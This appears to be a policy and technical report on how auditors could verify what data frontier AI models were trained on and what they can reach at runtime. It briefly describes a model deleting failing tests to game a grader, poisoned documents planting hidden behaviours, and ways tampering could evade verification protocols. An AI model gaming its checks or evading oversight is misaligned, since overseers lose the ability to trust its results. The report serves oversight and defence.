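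Human preference data consists of comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The rating instructions matter as much as the choices, because if raters were told to prefer confident answers, the model might learn to sound sure when it was wrong, and no individual rating would look odd. Developers also train a separate model to imitate the raters and score many more answers, and that model needs its own entry and hash.

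Reinforcement learning is harder to document because the model produces much of its own training material during the run. The developer can hash the tasks and graders beforehand, but it also has to keep the model's attempts and their scores. Suppose a grader gives full marks when a program passes its tests, and in some attempts the model deletes the tests that fail. Training then reinforces that behavior. An auditor could spot the problem fairly easily from the grader's code and a sample of high-scoring attempts, but not from the list of tasks alone, which would look like ordinary programming exercises.

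### Tracing a claim about hazardous biology

A developer might commit in its framework to removing documents on the enhancement of dangerous pathogens from its pretraining text. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes a similar claim from OpenAI's model card for an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), where the company wrote that it had filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". To audit such a commitment, the auditor and the developer first have to agree on which topics, languages and stages of training it covers.

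In this invented case, the log shows that the filter received 400 million documents, removed 4 million as hazardous and passed 396 million. The auditor's biologist picks a paper that the filter should have caught and finds it in the raw crawl. According to the log, version 3.2 of the filter gave the paper a risk score of 0.97, above the cut-off of 0.5, and removed it. The auditor searches the final training files for the paper's hash and finds nothing. This search would miss a copy with even one extra space, because its hash would be different. The auditor therefore also has to look for near-copies, such as the same paper on another website or a translation of it.

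The auditor then works backward, drawing 300 documents at random from the final training files listed in the manifest and tracing each one to its source and its filter decision. The records are complete for 297 of them. The other three have no filter decision, and all come from a licensed collection of science articles that a team added after the filtering had finished. The auditor could not have found this from the filter log alone. The document counts also differ, since 396 million documents passed the filter but the training run read 400 million.

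Next, the auditor takes version 3.2 from the developer's code repository and reruns it on 10,000 documents from the raw crawl. Nearly all the decisions should match the log. Tiny differences in calculation might change the decisions on a few documents that scored very close to 0.5. But if 200 decisions changed, the developer probably used a different version or cut-off from the one it recorded.

So far the auditor has checked only that the filter ran. To estimate what it missed, specialists could read 3,000 random documents from the 396 million that passed. But even if they found nothing hazardous, the formula for clean samples gives a possible failure rate of up to 0.1 per cent, or nearly 400,000 documents. Hazardous documents are too rare for random reading to measure the filter's performance reliably, so a better test is to run it on several hundred real documents that specialists already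 know to be hazardous. If it caught 490 out of 500, it would have missed 2 per cent. The specialists should also read documents that scored just below the cut-off, where misses are most likely.

A filter log is sensitive because it is effectively an index of the most dangerous documents in the crawl. The developer could reasonably insist that the auditor read it on the premises, and the Illinois Act allows this. The tests also depend on the manifest being a true list of what the run used, and establishing that takes separate work.

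### What the filtering experiments found

Two experiments from August 2025 show why an auditor should care about these details. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They tested whether a model trained without text on dangerous biology would resist later attempts to teach it the subject. They used related knowledge that specialists consider a harmless stand-in, to avoid working with truly dangerous material.

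The strictest filter O'Brien and colleagues used removed any document containing at least two of 6,178 listed terms, which was 8.42 per cent of 409.9 million pretraining documents, or about 34.5 million. They then tested the models on multiple-choice biology questions, excluding 405 that three other models could answer from the choices alone. The unfiltered model scored 43.0 per cent and the filtered one 35.4 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On a harder version that did not show the choices together, the unfiltered model scored 36.3 per cent and the filtered one 24.4 per cent, which is no better than chance. The average score on general tests fell only slightly, from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent.

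For auditors, the most important comparison is with another safeguard, circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of dangerous topics. On ordinary tests, it did about as well as filtering the training data. But after further training on harmless Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on about 300 million tokens of biology text. An auditor with only ordinary test scores could not have told a model that lacked the knowledge from one trained to suppress it. Retraining the model would reveal the difference, but few auditors are likely to get that much access to the weights, and reliable filter records would be an easier first check.

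*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the second experiment, in which Anthropic tested a filter for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Since guessing gives 25 per cent, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. By the same calculation, the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 42 per cent of the advantage on the multiple-choice questions and all of it on the harder version. The models and questions differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the filters, but the range shows that a developer's statement that it filtered its data conveys little without a measurement.

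Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can do well in its own evaluation and fail in use. They compared classifiers on model-written test documents, using a score that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. A classifier based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.96, and a much smaller one scored 0.94. But when they added the Claude classifier as a second filtering step on real pretraining text, the resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained without any filtering. They suspected that real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. An auditor should therefore measure misses on documents from the developer's own sources.

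The same caution applies to the *Deep Ignorance* word list, which caught about 98 per cent of the relevant documents in tests. Most of the labeled examples were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, so the list could easily do worse on forum posts. Between 42 and 56 per cent of the documents it flagged in those tests were harmless, so a count of removed documents is a poor measure of how much hazardous material the developer found.

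A filter's settings matter as much as the choice of filter. For the last phase of pretraining, O'Brien and colleagues tried a second-stage classifier with two cut-offs. The lower removed 4.96 per cent of the documents and the higher 2.02 per cent. A record that named only the classifier would not show which cut-off was used. Developers may also replace what they remove, as both teams did in some of their experiments, so an audit needs records of the replacements too.

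Some filters remove only parts of a document. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removing individual tokens suppressed unwanted abilities as effectively as removing whole documents, and did less damage to useful ones. Such a filter could leave the number of documents unchanged, so the log would have to record which parts of each document the developer removed.

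Nobody can be sure that filtering works equally well at the frontier, because the *Deep Ignorance* models used about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, roughly 3,000 times fewer than the Illinois threshold. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering also seems less effective against tendencies, such as producing toxic text, than against specialized knowledge. Even perfect filter records therefore support only a fairly narrow conclusion about what the model learned in pretraining.

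### Why the manifest should identify the generating model

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. An auditor can check samples of this text for harmful content, but that may not be enough. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a "teacher" model could pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a "student" model on the lists. The student became more likely to name that animal as its favorite.

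Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to actors and politicians. Each student trained on 10,000 examples. In the most striking case, a student whose teacher had instructions to favor Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for a student whose teacher had no such instructions.

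To check whether the data revealed the trait, the researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell the number lists of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that traits also passed through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, leaving nothing for a keyword search to find. In such cases, an auditor could inspect the data and find nothing wrong, while the teacher's identity and instructions would explain the trait.

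Researchers disagree about how much this matters for frontier models. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in one of their three models, and some students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with the standing instructions used in training, but in 12.9 per cent without them. The starting rate was 8.9 per cent.

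This objection is serious because a developer's main training runs normally adjust all the weights, but it doesn't settle the question. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The original experiments mostly failed to pass traits between different models, which suggested that teacher and student had to be closely related. But *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites later work in which natural language carried a trait between models with different architectures.

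Direct detection may improve. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that when researchers gave teacher models a trait by shifting their internal activity in a chosen direction, the weight changes from training on the teachers' data correlated with that direction. To use this, an auditor would need access to a model's internals and some idea of which trait to look for.

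The generator is worth recording however this dispute ends. The manifest needs one line to identify the checkpoint and another to give its instructions. If someone later finds a fault in that checkpoint, the developer can use the record to list every model trained on its output instead of having to guess.

### Rare poisoned documents

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in every size of model they tested. In a corpus of a billion documents, that is one in four million. The number of random documents an auditor must draw for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them is n, where

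(1 − 250/10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so n ≈ 3.0 ÷ (2.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>) ≈ 12 million

At a minute per document, reading the documents would take about 100 people a full year. A computer could scan them much faster, but it would need criteria for identifying poisoned documents. Sampling a poisoned document also doesn't help an auditor who fails to recognize it.

Provenance records make the search for poisoned data more practical by letting the auditor concentrate on sources that strangers can edit, late additions and data that skipped the usual checks. Once someone finds a poisoned document, the developer can use its hash and source to search for related ones and work out which models trained on them. The records cannot rule out poisoned data in a trusted source.

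### Overlap with test questions

Test questions and their answers spread across the web, and some end up in training data. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. The effect on a safety audit depends on the test. Leaked virology questions make a model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. If examples from a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests leak into training, the model may look safer than it is.

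The developer should record which tests it searched for, when, in which datasets and with what matching rule, and how many matches it found and removed. A typical rule might flag any passage that shares a long run of words with a test question, but this misses paraphrases and translations. The date matters because the search can't cover tests that appeared later. The search should also cover reinforcement-learning tasks, because suppliers may build them from the same public material as the tests.

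Companies long compared their models using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. Frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Because prior exposure raises a score and faulty tests lower it, a published score could be too high or too low.

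With an accurate record of which test problems appeared in the training data, an auditor could correct for exposure. Suppose a model solved 400 of 500 problems, a score of 80 per cent, and the records showed that 150 of the problems were in its training data. If it solved 145 of those and 255 of the other 350, its score on unseen problems would be 73 per cent. The exposed problems might have been easier, so the difference in scores is not an exact measure of memorization. Outsiders without the records can only look for signs of exposure in the model's output, such as a published fix reproduced word for word.

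### What disclosure rules obtain

Several rules already require developers to disclose some information about their training data, mainly to inform the public, copyright holders and regulators. None produces the records an auditor would need to test a specific claim.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. The documentation covers the type and provenance of the training data, how the provider obtained and selected it, the number of data points, and curation methods such as filtering. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Larger companies list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by volume of text. They report the amount of text in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10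 trillion tokens. A small website that supplied 250 poisoned documents would probably not appear in the summary.

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and any cleaning or processing. Developers may give the number of data points as a general range.

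The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), is a voluntary scoring exercise. CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, released in April 2025, one point out of 20 for training data. OpenAI earned that point for naming its web crawler and explaining how sites could opt out. Its statement that its pipeline "includes rigorous filtering" earned nothing because it gave no substantive information on the methods. OpenAI also did not earn the point available for naming an outside party with direct access to the data.

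| | Who receives it | Sources | Filtering | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation (statute) | Authorities, on request | Type, provenance and selection | Curation methods | No separate item |
| EU public summary (statute) | Public | Main datasets and top web domains | Measures on copyright opt-outs and illegal content | Models that generated it, if on the market |
| California AB 2013 (statute) | Public | Sources or owners, in summary | Whether the developer cleaned or processed data, and why | Whether the developer used it |
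| Transparency Index (voluntary) | Public | Five largest sources of each kind | Methods, purposes and techniques | Five largest sources and their purpose |
| Audit manifest (no legal basis of its own) | Auditor | Every dataset, with date, rights and hash | Version, cut-off, counts and individual decisions | Exact checkpoint, instructions and settings |

The Index scores companies on what they publish, not on the quality of their internal records, so OpenAI may keep excellent records despite its low score. Published summaries can still help an auditor find contradictions. If the public summary lists a large dataset that is missing from the manifest, one of the two is wrong.

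The EU's technical documentation comes closest to what an auditor needs, but a description of a filtering method does not show what happened to a particular document. An Illinois auditor could ask for the logs behind a commitment on training data, but Brundage and colleagues reserve access to the data itself for AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor might therefore confirm that a biology filter ran, with the right version and cut-off, but still have to rely on the developer's own figure for how much material the filter missed.

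## Checking that the model was trained on the data declared

A training manifest can match the developer's files and still omit data used to train the model. Suppose the developer in the biology example trained its model on the 400 million documents in its manifest, then continued for a few hours on a set of virology papers that it never listed. Every hash in the manifest would still match a file on the developer's servers, and the auditor could still trace any listed document to its source. Neither check would show which data produced the weights. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a tamper-evident ledger of training steps and warns that checking it shows that the records are intact, but not that the training happened as recorded.

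A developer could also claim safety training it skipped, or start from an older model's weights and omit the data that model was trained on. The Illinois Act doesn't require a developer to prove that its manifest is true. The methods for proving this are published proposals, not auditing standards, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to rule out serious deception only at AAL-4.

### Replaying parts of a training run

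The most direct check is to train the model again from the manifest and compare the weights. For a frontier model, this would cost as much as the original run, and the weights still wouldn't match exactly because small differences in how chips round their arithmetic add up over a long run. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to replay only parts of the training.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed the method in *Proof-of-Learning* for other purposes, to let the owner of a stolen model show who had trained it and to let a company that outsourced its training check that the work was done properly. The trainer logs the order of the data and saves the weights at intervals. A verifier loads one set of saved weights, repeats the training from there, and checks that the result is close to the next set.

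Their security analysis assumes a forger who wants to use less computing power than the real training took. That fits a thief, but a developer hiding data from its auditor has already done the real training and might be willing to use even more computing power to produce a convincing false record. Later researchers also found ways to forge the original kind of proof with little computing power. For example, a forger could choose supposedly random starting weights that were already close to the finished model, or construct training examples that pushed the weights in a chosen direction.

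*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal, called proof-of-training-data. The developer has to convince a verifier that particular data produced particular weights, and the test should work even against a developer willing to spend heavily on deception.

### What the developer fixes before training

Under this protocol, the developer hashes every document before training starts, adds a random number r of its own choosing, and hashes the whole list:

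s = H(H(d<sub>1</sub>), H(d<sub>2</sub>), …, H(d<sub>n</sub>), r)

The result, s, is the seed for a public random-number generator, which sets both the model's starting weights and the order of the training documents. Changing one letter of one document produces a different seed, and so a different order. If the developer later removed the virology papers from its declared data, the seed would no longer match the actual run. The developer also can't design a document to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it must choose all its documents before it knows what the weights will be when each one is used in training.

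The developer doesn't have to publish the seed, since the auditor can recompute it later from the data. Giving the auditor the seed before the run would still be sensible, as proof that the list of documents already existed.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, at least two for each pass through the data. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Afterwards, the developer hands over the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and all the checkpoints.

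### What the auditor tests

The auditor first checks that the last checkpoint is the model under audit and that the first checkpoint contains the starting weights that the seed produces. Both checks take little compute.

The next test relies on a model's tendency to memorize recent training data. A model's loss on a passage measures how badly it predicts the passage. Choi and colleagues found that this loss falls noticeably right after the model trains on the passage, and that the effect then slowly fades. They measured memorization as the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on the passage. If a model averages 3.20 on held-out text and 3.05 on a passage, its memorization score for that passage is 0.15. The auditor calculates these scores just before and just after each segment of the run, using about 1 per cent of the documents. If the developer's records are accurate, the scores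 should jump in the segment where the records show the model trained on those documents.

To test the declared order, the auditor compares each jump with the median jump for the whole dataset. If the order were false, each document would have an even chance of beating the median. The chance of at least 70 out of 100 beating it would then be about 1 in 25,000. The auditor can also use these scores to estimate how much declared data the developer skipped. In the GPT-2 experiment, this estimate could distinguish honest segments from those missing 5 per cent of the data.

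To detect data the developer never declared, the auditor looks at how far the weights moved between checkpoints. Memorization tests don't help here because the auditor has no passages to try. Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one training segment, either 50 per cent more text of the same kind or 5 per cent more in the form of computer code. In both cases the weights moved suspiciously far. Retraining the segment on the declared data alone then gave clearly different weights.

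An auditor should retrain some randomly chosen segments as well as the suspicious ones, because if a developer added data to every segment, no single one would look odd. Random selection works better the more segments the developer altered. If a run has 100 segments and the auditor retrains five at random, the chance of including at least one altered segment is 97 per cent when half are altered, but only 14 per cent when three are.

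Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take 1.3 per cent of the compute used in the original training, but this excludes retraining. Retraining five segments out of 100 would add 5 per cent. For a run of 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the tests and retraining together would occupy 1,000 chips for about a month if each performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. A frontier developer could supply that much compute, but the auditor has to find chips elsewhere or trust the developer's.

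The protocol also caught attempts to splice two training runs together and to invent checkpoints between real ones. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge three limitations. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments can go undetected, so the method can't rule out planted backdoors. A developer might also hide unusually large changes in the weights by briefly training at a lower learning rate than it reported. Finally, the protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because nobody can hash the model's attempts before it makes them. This is a serious gap because developers now rely so much on reinforcement learning.

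Confidentiality is another obstacle, since the auditor needs the data, code and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning parts of training in a data center that both sides trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes checking random samples of the records on computers with no outside connection. Both arrangements seem compatible with the security protocols that Illinois developers may impose.

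### Certificates written during training

Recent work has moved much of the checking into the training run. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) run a program alongside the training job that logs every weight update. Each log entry contains a hash of the data used and short fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. Each entry also depends on the previous one, so removing one breaks the chain. The program repeats a random sample of updates (1 per cent in the experiments) to check the results.

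Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to about 2 billion weights. At the largest size, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. It almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for an effective poisoning attack. Liu and Sharma also tried the statistical tests from Choi and colleagues and found them unreliable for detecting added data, which fits the warning Choi and colleagues gave.

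These detection rates apply to tampering spread evenly over the run. Suppose a developer slips 250 undeclared documents into training, one in each of 250 updates. If the program repeats 1 per cent of updates, the chance that it repeats at least one of these is 1 − 0.99<sup>250</sup>, or about 92 per cent. If all 250 documents go into one update, the chance falls to 1 per cent. If the poisoned documents are in the declared dataset, the certificate will still be valid, because the model did train on the data declared.

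For an audit, though, the main weakness is the program that signs the entries. In the fast version, it runs on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that nobody can imitate or alter its deliberately scrambled code. That assumption may be reasonable for their first application, a public leaderboard of research models, but a frontier developer has engineers who could spend months reverse-engineering the program. An auditor would therefore want something stronger, perhaps remote attestation from secure hardware. *OVIG* (2026) describes another approach, in which the trainer commits to its saved training states before it learns which intervals a committee will replay.

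### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a calculation followed stated rules without revealing the private data in it. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a proof that a model was trained correctly on a committed dataset, which reveals nothing else about the model or the data. A dataset is "committed" when the developer has already locked it into a short fingerprint, much like a hash. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) links such proofs to a manifest. For each training step, the developer proves that the data came from the committed set and that the weights changed as the rules required.

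This would be close to ideal for an auditor, but it is very expensive because the developer has to rewrite the calculation as a huge system of equations and account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the VeriLoRA system takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion weights. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself, and LoRA adjusts only a small add-on to the model. At that ratio, proving every step of a $100 million training run would cost around $100 billion.

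*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by having the developer prove only how well the model predicts a text chosen by the auditor. The developer locks the weights before the auditor chooses the text. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. Despite the words "proof of training" in the title, the method doesn't show which data produced the model. It would be more useful for confirming a test score when the auditor can't have the weights.

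*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes the most ambitious plan. The developer would publish hashes of its data, starting weights and training specification before the run, and hashes of intermediate results during it. Devices on the cables between servers would independently record the traffic. An auditor could then pick a training step and some random values from it, and the developer would have to prove that those values followed from the committed data and weights. Checking 4,605 random values would almost certainly expose an error that affected 1 per cent of all values in the step, but would have less than a half per cent chance of exposing one that affected one value in a million.

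Peigné and colleagues estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, not counting the cost of the proofs. Nobody has built the system. Peigné and colleagues list thirteen unsolved problems and expect a working prototype to take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029, after the first Illinois audits have begun. The design also does not cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. One advantage is that the training specification would stay private. Proofs of training normally reveal the procedure, which is often a trade secret, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

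### Accounting for the computing power

An auditor can learn a good deal without replaying anything, by comparing the computing power that the declared run needed with what the developer's chips could supply. The rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token gives

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and about four into working out how to adjust the weights. For a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the active weights, meaning those the model uses for a given token.

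Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 200 billion active weights on 15 trillion tokens, using a cluster of 20,000 chips that it had for 90 days. Each chip averaged 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, including time spent waiting for data.

Needed: 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

Available: 20,000 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>

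The cluster could have finished the declared run in 26 days. The other 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be enough for two more runs of the same size, so the auditor has to ask what the chips were doing. There are plenty of innocent answers. Chip-days are the easiest unit for comparing them, because a chip that serves customers or waits for repairs takes up time without doing many operations. An honest developer might account for its 1.8 million chip-days like this:

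| Use | Chip-days | Records that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared run | 520,000 | Training log, checkpoints, manifest |
| Abandoned first attempt | 300,000 | Its own log and checkpoints; engineers' messages about the fault |
| Small experiments | 330,000 | Job scheduler's log, matched to research notes |
| Serving customers | 400,000 | Request counts, matched to customer bills |
| Idle or under repair | 180,000 | Power readings, repair tickets |
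| Unexplained | 70,000 | None |

The auditor can test each line. Idle chips draw less power than busy ones, so if a developer claims 180,000 idle chip-days, its electricity bills should show a drop. An abandoned attempt should have left checkpoints, and the auditor should ask whether the final model started from one of them. If it did, the training data from the abandoned attempt belongs in the manifest too.

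The unexplained 70,000 chip-days are only 4 per cent of the total, but at full speed they amount to 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, enough to train a model of 40 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. By contrast, training the 200-billion-weight model on 300 million tokens of biology text, the amount used in the *Deep Ignorance* retraining attack, would take about ten chip-days, which no auditor could find in a total of 1.8 million. Compute accounting can therefore reveal a large hidden training run, but it could not have revealed the use of the virology papers.

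The auditor should also check the speed of the chips, because at 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, the same cluster could have performed just over 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, enough to cross the Illinois threshold. The auditor should calculate the speed from the times in the training log and not accept a round number from management. The formula can also be used to check published figures. Peigné and colleagues cite about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on 16,384 chips for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. This implies about 15.6 trillion tokens and, at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, 67 days of training. If a developer's manifest listed only 5 trillion tokens for such a run, the auditor would ask the developer to explain the difference.

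A cloud provider's invoices would give the auditor outside evidence for some of these figures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as raw evidence of how the developer used the cluster. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes a way to verify that a data center's work has a property found in serving customers but not in frontier training. This method could help with the 400,000 chip-days in the table. Neither proposal would reveal a cluster the auditor didn't know about.

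### Membership inference

People without access to any of these records can still try membership inference, which means using a model's outputs to judge whether a text was in its training data. In the simplest version, the tester measures the model's loss on the text. An unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on it. But models also predict clichés and legal boilerplate well without having been trained on the particular document, so a low loss means little until the tester knows the false-positive rate, which is how often texts outside the training data score just as low.

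Suppose a tester checks 10,000 documents, of which the model was trained on 100. The test flags 30 of those 100. If it also flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 unseen documents, there are 495 false alarms, and only about one in eighteen flagged documents was in the training data. If the false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent, there are about 10 false alarms, and about three in four flagged documents were in the training data. A tester who doesn't know the false-positive rate can't tell which case applies, so a flag can't prove that the developer used a document.

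To measure the rate, the tester needs texts that the model has certainly never seen but that otherwise resemble the suspect ones. Outsiders often can't get them. They could use articles published after the model's training ended, but newer articles cover different events, and the test might pick up the difference in date rather than in exposure. An auditor is better placed, because the protocol from Choi and colleagues sets aside a random part of the dataset before training. Those documents are a natural comparison group if the auditor has confirmed that the developer kept them out of the training run.

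Membership inference works better as a source of leads than as proof. A model may retain little of a document it was trained on only once, months before training ended, so a negative result doesn't clear the developer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists membership inference as a possible way to verify training data, but leaves it to future research to establish how robust existing methods are and how to prove that a developer did not use a text. A developer's denial also needs testing, even when training records support it. Choi and colleagues cite experiments on small networks in which researchers forged such records to support false claims about the data.

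### What each method adds

| Method | What it adds to the developer's own records | What the auditor needs | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | Evidence that the declared data produced the checkpoints | Data, code, checkpoints and chips | Small additions; reinforcement learning |
| Training certificates | A record of every update, with random replays | The certificate and the starting state | Tampering with a few updates; a forged signing program |
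| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Near-certainty about each step proved, with the data kept private | The proofs and the committed fingerprints | Any step the developer can't afford to prove |
| Compute accounting | A limit on the size of any hidden run | Chip inventory, job logs, power readings and bills | Small runs; undeclared clusters |
| Membership inference | Leads on texts missing from the manifest | The model's outputs and comparable unseen texts | Texts that left little trace |

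For the first Illinois audits, compute accounting is the most realistic of these, because it relies on records that a large company should already have. It is weak with small amounts of data, which is a good reason to combine it with some replay. But replay requires the developer to decide before training begins to fix the seed, record the order of the data and keep the checkpoints, because an auditor can't reconstruct them afterwards. Some of the models audited in 2028 will probably start training in 2027, so developers and auditors would have to agree on these steps well before the law takes effect.

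## Records of what data a model can reach when it runs

A model can take in new data each time someone uses it, even after training ends. An assistant that learned nothing about a company's salaries in training can report them accurately if it can open the payroll file. Inference-time data access means everything a model can read or act on while it runs. The training manifest doesn't cover this access, so auditors need other records.

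A running model can reach data through seven main channels. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions. A search tool may add documents, and users may connect their email or other accounts. Tools let the model run code or change files, and credentials (passwords, keys and temporary tokens) determine which systems accept its requests. The model may also have a network connection and a memory that keeps notes between sessions. For each channel, an auditor needs a record of what the developer permits, a record of what happened, and a test that compares the two.

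| Channel | What the developer permits | What happened | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Approved text, with its version and hash | Hash of the prompt behind each answer | Look for answers with an unapproved hash |
| Retrieved documents | Each user's right to open each document | Documents found, removed and passed to the model | Ask for a planted document from an account with no right to it |
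| Connected accounts | The user's consent and its limits | The account provider's access log | Look for access outside those limits or after the user withdrew consent |
| Tools | List of tools, with the actions that need approval | Tool calls, and the log of the system each tool acted on | Match the two logs; try a forbidden action |
| Credentials | Owner, rights and expiry date of each key | Every use of the key | Look for uses after expiry or by an unexpected program |
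| Network | List of permitted destinations | Firewall or cloud provider's traffic log | Compare them; try a forbidden destination |
| Memory | What the model may store, for whom and for how long | Notes written, read and deleted | Store a harmless code word in one user's session and look for it in another's |

No statute prescribes these records, so an Illinois auditor would have to rely on the framework's coverage of internal use. Voluntary guidelines from the Cloud Security Alliance call for several of them, including an inventory of identities that separates people, service accounts (used by programs) and AI agents. The guidelines also call for auditors to check that logs include failed attempts as well as successful ones. A blocked attempt may be the earliest sign that an agent is looking for a way around its limits.

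### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer asks her company's AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, why last night's evaluation crashed. The log's first entry should record her user account, the time and the request. It should also identify the model checkpoint and the versions of the system prompt, tool list and access rules, because these may have changed by the time an auditor reads the log.

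The agent then needs an identity. In a good design, a credential service gives it a key that expires within an hour, identifies both the agent and the engineer, and grants only rights that she already has. If all agents shared one permanent key, the document store would record the same name whenever an agent used it, and an auditor would struggle to tell whose request led to which document.

The agent's search finds five documents. An access check removes two that the engineer has no right to open, and the agent reads the other three. It then uses a tool to read the crashed job's log, which points to a faulty software package. When it tries to fetch the package's source code from a public website, the firewall blocks the connection. The agent gets a copy from the company's internal package server instead, writes its answer and saves a note about the fault in the team's shared memory.

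The auditor can check this account against the records of the sign-in service, credential service, document store, firewall and package server. If the document store recorded four reads and the agent's log lists three, the log omits a read. The auditor should also trace how later sessions use the saved note. If the note quotes a document that only the engineer may open, her colleagues' agents can read the quotation without passing the access check.

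An article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes an assistant that correctly answers a question about executive pay from someone who had no right to the data. An auditor who saw only the saved question and answer would find nothing wrong. According to ISACA, an audit trail must also show who or what made the request, what data the system retrieved or refused, which safeguards were in force, and which model and configuration produced the answer.

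### Comparing permitted destinations with network traffic

A developer might declare that its evaluation sandbox, a closed environment for testing agents, can contact 12 destinations. The auditor gets the cloud provider's traffic log for the quarter and finds traffic to 15. Ten are on the list, and the developer can probably remove the two listed destinations that nobody used. Of the five undeclared destinations, two are time servers, one is the package server's old address and one is a supplier's error-reporting service, whose reports could carry data out. Nobody at the company recognizes the fifth, which received three gigabytes over a weekend.

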